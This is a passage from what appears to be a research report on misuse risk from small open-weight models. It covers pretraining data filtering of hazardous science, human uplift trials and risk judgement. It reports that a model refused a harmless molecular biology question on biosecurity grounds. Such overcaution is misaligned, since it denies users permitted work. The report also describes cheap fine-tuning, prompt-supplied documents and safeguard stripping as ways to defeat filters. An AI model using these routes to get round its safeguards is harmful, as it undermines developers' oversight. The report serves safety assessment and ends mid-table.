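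Comparing finished models can't show what filtering did. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP biology and Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%. OpenAI had filtered biology text out of gpt-oss's training data, but the similar scores don't show that filtering had no effect, because the two models also differ in size, data and training methods. An outsider would need an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to tell whether filtering changed its score. Similarly, a small model's low chemistry score could be due to a filter, the model's size or a pretraining mixture with little chemistry in it.

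O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed exam questions along with the biology, leaving them worse at taking tests. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed the target biology. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 points.

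Chance is harder to rule out, because the comparison uses a single model for each filtering recipe. The weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher on LAMBADA, which has little to do with biology, so some scores may vary by several points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the main result, because all four combinations of the two filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried lowered the multiple-choice biology score by 6 to 9 points and the other biology score by 10 to 12.

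### How long a deliberate gap lasts

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse or by scrambling what it has learned about a subject. Further training usually undoes these safeguards within several hundred steps (parameter updates). O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the target subject. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model.

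Training on unrelated text undid a safeguard added after pretraining, but it did not make the filtered models any better at biology. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove such a safeguard without meaning to.

The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such training run at about $50 and estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100. That estimate slightly understates the filter's durability, since the models had not fully caught up by the end of the run. But O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

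O'Brien and colleagues expect the real obstacle to be getting good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and text on truly hazardous subjects should be harder to assemble. But that sum includes the cost of writing test questions, so the text alone cost less. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting text relates to the text's effect.

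Filtering offers almost no protection when the information is in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. A safeguard added after pretraining stopped models from using documents this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied document.

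The researchers also tried to reinforce the gap by training models on false statements about the subject. This failed, and the false documents often raised the biology scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) has since said that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that the paper may have been too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien thought search was a minor problem because a person with a search engine could find the same documents without the model. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning was based too much on the chatbots of the time and underestimated how much agents would be able to do with what they find.

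### Filtering at other sizes and in finer detail

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and deleted single tokens instead of whole documents. If a gardening page contains one sentence about a disease, their method hides that sentence and keeps the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, the models lost less ability in biology than they did when whole documents were deleted.

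They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, it could match the document-filtered model with about one thirtieth of the computation, and the token-filtered model with less than one 7,000th. Even unfiltered models of that size do poorly on medicine, but the token-filtered ones scored around chance on medical examinations and often produced nonsense about symptoms.

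In the other study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during pretraining, pushed the model's parameters away from predicting it. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. This is promising, but it covers only one harmless subject, and 1 billion parameters is at the very bottom of the small range.

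Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The largest model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but no worse with other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the ability for at most about $80 of computing. Protein language models do not write text, so the result applies only loosely to models that do.

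The researchers here who varied model size all found that filtering has a bigger effect in larger models, but they disagree about whether larger models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Neither group tested models above 3 billion parameters, so the question is open for most small language models.

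### Deliberate and accidental gaps compared

A small model's accidental gaps are mainly rare facts, whether or not they are hazardous. The model may not know the density of an obscure solvent but can still describe a famous chemical disaster. A filter selects training text by subject, so it removes well-known facts along with rare ones. It also removes harmless text that resembles the subject, such as the basketball article.

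Accidental gaps also include partial knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 models had stored some facts they could not recall, and a different prompt or a little training might bring some of them back. A filter instead keeps the model from reading most of the text on a subject. Suppose a fact appears 1,000 times in the pretraining data and the filter misses 2% of documents at random. About 20 mentions remain, probably too few for a small model to learn the fact but possibly enough for a very large one. In practice, misses are unlikely to be random. A filter built on English text, for example, may overlook the same fact in every document in another language.

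An accidental gap shrinks as models get larger, but the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model tends to grow, because the unfiltered model learns the subject faster. Filtered models also improve with size, so a developer who filters a subject still has to test how much each larger model knows about it. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations.

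A deliberate gap is easier to check than an accidental one, provided the developer also trains an unfiltered copy. Training that copy is expensive but feasible. O'Brien and colleagues ran all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, and a company could test the filter on a smaller pair of models before the main run. Developers can compare a model that has an accidental gap only with other models that differ in many ways. Nobody seems to have measured how much further training would fill an accidental gap in rare chemical facts. It might take less than for a filtered subject, because the training data already covered the surrounding chemistry.

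The first kind of gap is therefore a poor safeguard, and the second a moderate one. A developer who knows only that the model scored badly can't tell whether the next version will also score badly, or how easily a user could raise the score.

### What would change for chemistry

The most direct evidence on chemistry comes from Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. The filtered models answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered models, with an error of about 0.4 points on each. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing. The filtered models were not significantly worse at general knowledge,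 programming or prose.

The effect is real but small, and the model did poorly on the subject either way. Corrected for guessing, its score was about 12% before filtering and 8% after. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for chemistry, and they did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge. No published experiment seems to have filtered chemistry alone.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. They tried six ways of detecting harmful text and tested most of them on documents written by a language model. The best method in those tests used a large model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. They instead used it as a second check on text that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered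 data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

Chemistry would make the detection problem worse. A keyword list that has only a substance's common name will miss a page that gives a SMILES string or refers to "compound 3". Other words appear too often in unrelated text. Chlorine, for example, was a weapon in the First World War but also disinfects swimming pools. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the target subject, and chlorine would surely fail that rule. A filter for chemistry would therefore depend more on a classifier that takes context into account.

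A chemistry filter could also do more harm to the model's knowledge of the surrounding field. The biology filter deleted 8.42% of all documents, while chemistry probably makes up only about 1% of web text. An equally imprecise chemistry filter could therefore delete most of the chemistry in the corpus while removing only a small share of all documents. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work durably for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within them, and hazardous chemistry is a narrow topic within a very useful field.

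Removing a subject from the training data mostly hurts legitimate users. A water engineer, a poison-centre nurse and a student revising for an exam all need facts about toxic substances, often to avoid harm. A small offline model is especially useful to some of them, but it contains little chemistry knowledge even before filtering. They could give a filtered model reference documents, but a misuser could get around the filter the same way.

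Token filtering may reduce this drawback, since it can keep the harmless parts of a page. Developers can also put knowledge of the subject in a removable part of the model. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, describes adding a group of processing units for each sensitive subject. Only that group learns from text on its subject. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A developer could publish the weights without the chemistry group and give vetted chemists the complete model. A single training run would produce both versions. The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, so chemistry is again untested. Anthropic also warns that some sensitive abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method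 to separate.

A different objection is that a model has to know a subject to recognise what it should refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous passages in the training data and labelling them with a special marker. This can only work if the company keeps control of the marker and the weights, so it does not help with open-weight models. Rathi and Radford's results weaken the objection. Their token-filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions, and one version refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. But filtered models were worse at telling branches of medicine apart. In chemistry, a model with the same weakness could refuse questions about drain cleaner as readily as questions about weapons.

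### How common filtering is

Casper and colleagues looked at what developers say about their safeguards. They took the ten organisations whose models people had downloaded most by October 2025 and chose the most popular 2025 model from each. Six of the ten reported some curation of training data for safety:

| What the developer reported | Models |
|---|---|
| A section | Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Phi-4 |
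| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA, GLM-4.5 |

The figure is weak evidence of how many developers remove hazardous science, because some of the six descriptions concern later training rather than pretraining, and a developer that reports nothing may still have filtered. Safety curation can also target other material. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's pretraining data, and postponed filters aimed at individual harms until future models.

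EleutherAI noted in 2025 that no company that reported filtering its training data had explained its method, said how much it removed, or measured the effect on what the model could do. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold these details and also worry about copyright claims. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

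Newer announcements have the same weakness. The Chinese company Moonshot said in 2026 that it had filtered data to limit a Kimi model's hacking ability, but O'Brien considers the results on the company's private tests fairly weak. When a developer says it filtered chemistry out of its training data, an assessor should ask what share of the documents it removed, how a copy trained on unfiltered data scored, and how the filtered model scored after further training and with documents in the prompt.

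## Testing whether missing knowledge limits what people can do

Tests and filters show what a model doesn't know, but to learn whether those gaps limit what people can do, researchers have to give people a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Several groups have run such trials, mostly in biology and, as far as the published details show, always with leading commercial models. Nobody seems to have published one on a small language model. The trials are still relevant to small models because they help explain why a model's advice succeeds or fails. Wrong advice seems to have hindered novices considerably, even when it came from the best models of mid-2025.

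### How a trial works

Human uplift trials are designed like trials of medicines. Researchers recruit people like the users they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups, so that the keenest chatbot users don't all end up in one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a harmless one that requires similar skills to the dangerous task. Graders who don't know which group each participant was in then score the results.

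Before the trial starts, the researchers write down the main measure and a margin, which is the smallest difference they would count as important. Suppose the margin is a ratio of 1.5, and 24 of 80 people finish a harmless task with the model while 20 of 80 finish it without. The ratio of the completion rates is 1.2, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.0. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the model gave no uplift, because the true ratio could be above or below the margin. A developer can claim that the uplift is below the margin only if the top of the interval is below it.

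### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the results.

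The tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

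Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Under the trial's statistical test, about 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant.

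Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this, because completing the sequence requires success at every task.

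The individual tasks give a clearer picture, and a slightly more favourable one for AI:

- In cell growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, which just misses significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.
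- Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of the DNA task.
- A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

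The benefit is most likely modest, but the upper limit of 2.6 means it could be larger. The trial was too small to show that AI less than doubles a novice's chances.

The participants did use the models, averaging 23 prompts a day. More use did not predict more success at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

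### The wrong advice in the transcripts

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing the work by hand. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Both explanations predict the same low success rate, so telling them apart meant looking at where participants went wrong. That is laborious, and METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages as one of the open problems for such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

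In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis focused on choosing the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, a part of the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them made the right product, which suggested that most people failed in the lab work.

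But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, of which the right ones were only some. The laboratory notebooks showed what people had used in their last attempt:

| People with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered materials | 60 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So about half of the people who reached the bench could not have succeeded, regardless of their manual skill. Of the 29 who could have, 12 did, or 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. The 41% is probably a slightly high estimate of hands-on success, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

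In the transcripts, models frequently gave incorrect advice, partly because some prompts were poorly written, which the mid-2025 models handled badly. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice and no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. For one problem, a 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method, while a mid-2025 model got both wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

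Their analysis does not show that people with AI chose worse than people without it. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups ordered the correct materials at similar rates, although that finding relies on the lenient count. The AI group placed its first orders sooner, so the models seem to have made people faster but not more accurate.

To avoid this mistake, a model needed to read and compare DNA sequences that the participants already had, and to know a few standard methods. These skills have improved quickly at a fixed model size, unlike the recall of rare facts. A small model released in late 2026 might therefore avoid some mistakes that the largest models made a year earlier, and someone could easily check this by giving it the same harmless problem.

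### Uplift on a screen

People gain much more from AI when the task is to answer questions on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

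*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a large ratio, but most answers were still wrong. (The 4.16 does not exactly match the ratio of these rounded percentages, presumably because it comes from a statistical model.) For a misuse assessment, a rise of this size from a low base is still a warning sign.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models alone scored 55 to 61%, though some of that lead may be because they were newer than the models the novices used. The novices apparently didn't ask the right questions, or they rejected good answers.

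Scale AI, the company that ran the study, reports that the advantage of having AI usually grew as people spent longer on a task, but shrank on a set of long virology tasks. The researchers had given everyone a key reference paper for those tasks, and the company thinks this probably reduced the benefit of AI. If so, part of the models' benefit on other tasks came from supplying knowledge. A small model without that knowledge would help less in this way, but that would matter less to someone who found the right paper.

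### DualChem

Chemistry has had much less attention. The most direct evidence is DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI released in October 2026 under an agreement with CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Government officials chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that models can't be trained on them.

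*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results on a set of questions about laboratory chemistry, from designing molecules to purifying them and checking the result. All the questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve ordinary research or harm. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote them, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. More than 30 frontier models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

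The 16-point gain raised the participants' score by a factor of 1.5. This is much smaller than the factor among biology novices, but these participants were not novices and started from a higher base. Their score with help was about the same as the average model's score on its own. Unless they were using one of the weaker models, their own training seems to have added little to the model's answers.

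Scale AI also tested whether the models identify dual-use questions and how they respond to them. The models often flagged questions as potentially dual-use but still gave substantive answers. Their severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

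DualChem's result on human performance would be more useful for judging small models if participants had used models of several sizes. It shows that frontier models know enough laboratory chemistry to improve a chemistry graduate's answers, but it has no results for people without training. Giving a better answer also doesn't necessarily mean that someone can complete the laboratory work.

### Amazon's trials of planning

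Amazon has tested chemistry alongside the other three CBRN fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 people each write plans for misuse in one field, but nobody carried them out. In every field except nuclear, participants had to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but not finished a degree in it. The researchers left out people with no training, who probably couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts, who could already manage without it.

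The study had three groups of participants. The first planned without the model on day one and revised the plan with it on day two. The second planned without the model and then stopped, and the third had the model from the start. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Technical experts judged the science, and specialists in security and terrorism judged practical matters, such as the chance that the authorities would intervene.

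To meet the margin, a difference had to be statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, and it had to be at least 10% of the scale, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Under the stated rule, it had to meet both criteria for new plans and for revised ones.

| Field | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Uplift above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
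| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show that the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to uplift. The graders rated the instruction almost equally highly in both, but only the radiological plans improved by more than the margin. That improvement was mainly in the science of plans that people wrote from scratch. Perhaps people with a search engine could already find most of the relevant chemistry, but the trial was not designed to explain the difference.

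In chemistry, the model did not improve the science of the plans at all, but it did improve the practical side of plans that people had already written, and that gain came close to the margin. Gupta and colleagues conclude that technical and operational uplift need separate analysis. This matters for a small model because a gap in its chemistry knowledge would presumably do little to stop it from improving the practical parts of a plan.

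The finding of no uplift in three fields is weaker than it sounds. Each group in each field had only 35 to 49 people. Requiring two comparisons to pass, with a correction for multiple tests, also makes a false alarm unlikely but a missed effect more likely. An assessor who wants reassurance would rather risk a false alarm than miss a real effect. The scores are also experts' guesses about what would happen, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

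Krishna and colleagues' report on Nova 2.0 Lite appears to describe the same work. In an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, run by the contractor Nemesys Insights, the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological field. As in the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the gain was in the scientific and technical parts of the plans. Amazon responded by adding safeguards.

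The two publications belong to one research programme. They share five authors, the same contractor, Amazon's threshold and the same pattern of results. It is less certain that they describe a single trial, because Gupta and colleagues do not name their model and the participant counts differ. The larger count might include the graders or people whose plans the researchers discarded. It is safest to treat the two publications as one piece of evidence rather than two independent findings of radiological uplift.

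Despite its name, Nova 2.0 Lite is a model Amazon calls "frontier-scale", so this wasn't a trial of a small model. Gupta and colleagues also report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon changed its training and content filters. A developer of an open-weight model can copy only part of this fix, since users can switch off any filter outside the model.

### Why wrong advice costs a novice more

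Joe Torres, a leader of the Active Site trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to notice such mistakes or ask useful follow-up questions, while experts can discard the bad part of an answer and use the rest.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *h* be the chance that a person gets a question right alone, *m* the chance that the model does, and *d* the chance that the person notices when the model is wrong. Assume that someone who notices a mistake falls back on their own answer, that nobody rejects a correct answer, and that the person's knowledge is unrelated to the model's. The expected score is then

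score = m + (1 − m) × d × h

The table applies this to someone who scores 32% alone, like the chemistry graduates in DualChem.

| Model's own score | Person notices no mistakes | Notices half | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 46% |

Copying every answer from the stronger model raises a person's score, but copying every answer from the weaker one leaves them worse off than working alone. To break even with the weaker model, they have to catch nearly half of its mistakes. A person with good judgement can still gain 14 points from a model that is wrong four times out of five. The assumptions are generous, since people do reject correct answers, and people and models tend to get the same obscure facts wrong.

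Even a model that is right 20% of the time helps a novice who would score 5% alone. On separate questions with no penalty for a wrong answer, missing knowledge reduces uplift but doesn't remove it.

Laboratory work is different because the steps depend on one another. If a task requires ten correct decisions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, a person who follows it blindly gets all ten right 35% of the time. At 70% per decision, this falls to 3%. Someone who catches and corrects half of the mistakes raises these figures to 60% and 20%, so noticing mistakes helps proportionally more when the model is weak. A failed experiment also rarely shows which decision was wrong. In the Active Site trial, participants had unlimited attempts but only eight weeks, and a wrong choice early on could set them back days.

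Small models do poorly by this calculation on rare chemical facts. They have learned fewer of these facts than larger models and seldom answer "I don't know." At least one popular 4-billion-parameter model reports nearly the same high confidence whether its answer is right or wrong. A novice therefore gets no signal of when to stop trusting the answers.

The difference between novices and experts is plausible, but no trial has tested it properly. In one trial, prior biology experience did not change AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but everyone in it was close to a beginner. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, but GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction. To settle this, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same model and record how often each group noticed a wrong answer.

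### Where facts are not the obstacle

A sceptic could still doubt that missing facts protect anyone, because much of the help people get from a model is not factual. A model can explain an unfamiliar term, turn a vague goal into a list of steps, and suggest what to check after a failure. The Active Site results offer some support for this view, since people with AI started tasks more often and got further through them even when they didn't finish. In Amazon's trial, the practical side of the chemical plans improved but the science did not.

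These gains came from models with extensive knowledge, so a model with large knowledge gaps may not give the same help. A good plan for a laboratory task has to include facts such as the right materials and the right order of steps. But a small model can look up some of these facts with a search engine or in a textbook, so it seems reasonable to expect its help with planning to fall less than its closed-book chemistry score suggests.

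The opposite objection is that people who lack materials, equipment or hands-on skill will fail whatever the model knows, so its ignorance adds no protection. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, nobody can learn to troubleshoot a delicate experiment from a textbook alone. Only about 6% of the Active Site participants completed the core tasks, even in a stocked laboratory. Real misusers would also have to buy or build what they needed.

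The evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier has weakened, though. SecureBio and RAND traced many of the failures to decisions people made before touching any equipment. More than half of the novices in both groups managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Since participants found YouTube so useful, some practical know-how may be available online.

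A small model's gap in chemistry therefore protects people only when a misuser is held back by a lack of facts, has the model as their best source, and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Active Site transcripts show that this can happen in a real laboratory, but not how often.

### What the trials imply for small models

None of these trials used a model known to be small. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with people, from 2023 to 2026, and most of the models named there are leading commercial ones such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND did not name the models in its 2024 trial, and companies rarely publish the sizes of the others. In one of the listed studies, a 2025 trial by Anthropic of two of its own models, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.53 and the lighter Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.70. This is consistent with more capable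 models giving more uplift, but each condition had only 8 to 10 people.

The Active Site trial can serve as a rough guide to a small model released in late 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, models that run on a gaming card trail the best ones by 6 to 12 months or slightly more on general tests, so some of them may now reason about as well as the models in that trial did. They still hold fewer rare facts. If both things are true, a novice using such a model for a similar laboratory task would probably get a modest benefit at most, with some wasted work because of wrong advice. Three things make this guess uncertain:

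- The trial itself could not rule out a benefit of up to about 2.6 times.
- It tested biology, and small models may be relatively weaker in chemistry.
- Someone could give the small model search tools or further training, which would correct some of the wrong advice.

A trial to test this would use a harmless chemistry task with a measurable result, such as preparing food dye solutions and finding the concentration of an unknown one. One group would have only a search engine, another would also have the small model, and a third would have a search engine and a larger model from the same family. Comparing the two groups with models would show the effect of the small model's knowledge gaps, and comparing each with the search-only group would show how much each model helps beyond search. Including both beginners and people with chemistry degrees would test whether wrong advice affects them differently.

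Such a trial would have to be large. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%. By the same method, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 320 people per group, and detecting a doubling of the internet group's actual rate of 6.6% would take about 350. The difference between a small model and a larger one is likely to be smaller still. Scoring each step, as Hong and colleagues did, requires fewer participants and shows where they get stuck. For a small model, the graders should also record every wrong fact in the transcripts and whether the participant noticed it, because a low success rate alone can't show whether missing knowledge was the cause.

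## Reaching a judgement about misuse risk

Few developers will run a trial with hundreds of people before releasing a small model, so most judgements about misuse rely on evidence that is easier to collect. Assessors should start with what a would-be misuser could use instead of the model. If something better is just as easy to get, it hardly matters how much chemistry the small model knows. Otherwise, assessors have to find out how large the model's knowledge gap is and how long it will last.

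### What else a misuser could use

Almost everyone has a search engine, but Casper and colleagues point out that experts find answers in their field on the web more effectively than other people do. A beginner with a search engine therefore starts from a lower baseline and has more to gain from a model. They suspect that a model trained on a subject would likewise search it better than one with no knowledge of it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

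Larger open-weight models are usually the strongest alternative. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. That figure is for general ability, and the lag in chemistry could be longer or shorter.

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer, but anyone can rent access to them over the internet. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gave several models search tools and a harmless question about how a method for preparing patient samples works, and an expert molecular biologist graded their reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shared the highest grade, 85%, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents. Claude Opus 5 got 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question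 and one judge aren't enough to rank these models, and Kimi K3 got only 75% at a lower effort setting, but the test shows that a large open model can give a good answer for a few cents.

RAND reached a similar conclusion about ability in a 2026 study of open-weight models and biosecurity. In a RAND interview, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra also stressed that getting information out of a model is a small step towards an attack, which would still require materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent. Guerra did not name the models or give scores, so it is hard to tell how close their capabilities are to those of frontier models. The study concerned biology, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent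 for chemistry.

If RAND is right, a small model's knowledge gaps do not hold back anyone who is willing to use a larger open model. Releasing the small model then adds little risk, although the total risk could still be high. Guerra was fairly reassuring about the current total risk in biology, saying in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

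The help a release adds is the best result a person can get with the new model minus the best result they could get without it. Suppose a person doing a harmless chemistry task scores 40 out of 100 with a search engine alone, 50 if they also use the new small model, and 65 if they instead add a larger open model.

- For someone who can use the larger model, the release adds nothing, because they have no reason to use the small one.
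- For someone who would otherwise have only the search engine, it adds 10 points.
- If an older small model already gives that second person a score of 48, it adds 2 points.

The release therefore helps some people more than others. The average gain would be close to zero if most people can use the larger model, but an average is a poor guide to rare and severe harms, so an assessor should look at the people who gain the most.

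### When someone would still choose the small model

A person may prefer a small model because it is cheap, private or available offline. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, open-weight models tend to cost less than closed ones. Renting an open model is less private than running one locally, because the questions go to the company that hosts it.

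Running the largest open models privately takes a lot of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 800 gigabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4. For a person who insists on using their own laptop, a new model should therefore be compared with the best existing model that fits on that laptop. There are many such models, and in December 2026 some with around 30 billion parameters run on a good gaming card. A new model with 8 billion parameters would have to beat all of these to give this person something they didn't already have.

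A model running offline can't search the web, so its stored knowledge matters more than in any other setting. Its closed-book score is the best available guide to how it will perform offline, although someone could save documents beforehand and give them to the model.

A misuser's resources matter too. RAND (2026), announcing a strategy against AI-enabled biological weapons, says that cutting off access to information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources or little expertise. A well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop this way, and the threat of being caught may work better. Missing knowledge in a small model can therefore be expected to hinder only the lone novice, who is also the most likely to be misled by its wrong answers. But a lone novice can rent a large open model for a few cents, so the gap reduces risk only when someone with few resources can't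 or won't use the larger models and no better small model is available.

### How Google and the Apertus developers judged their models

The table compares Google's judgements about its Gemma models with one from *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) about a family of Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Models | What the developer tested | What it left out | What the conclusion rests on |
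|---|---|---|---|
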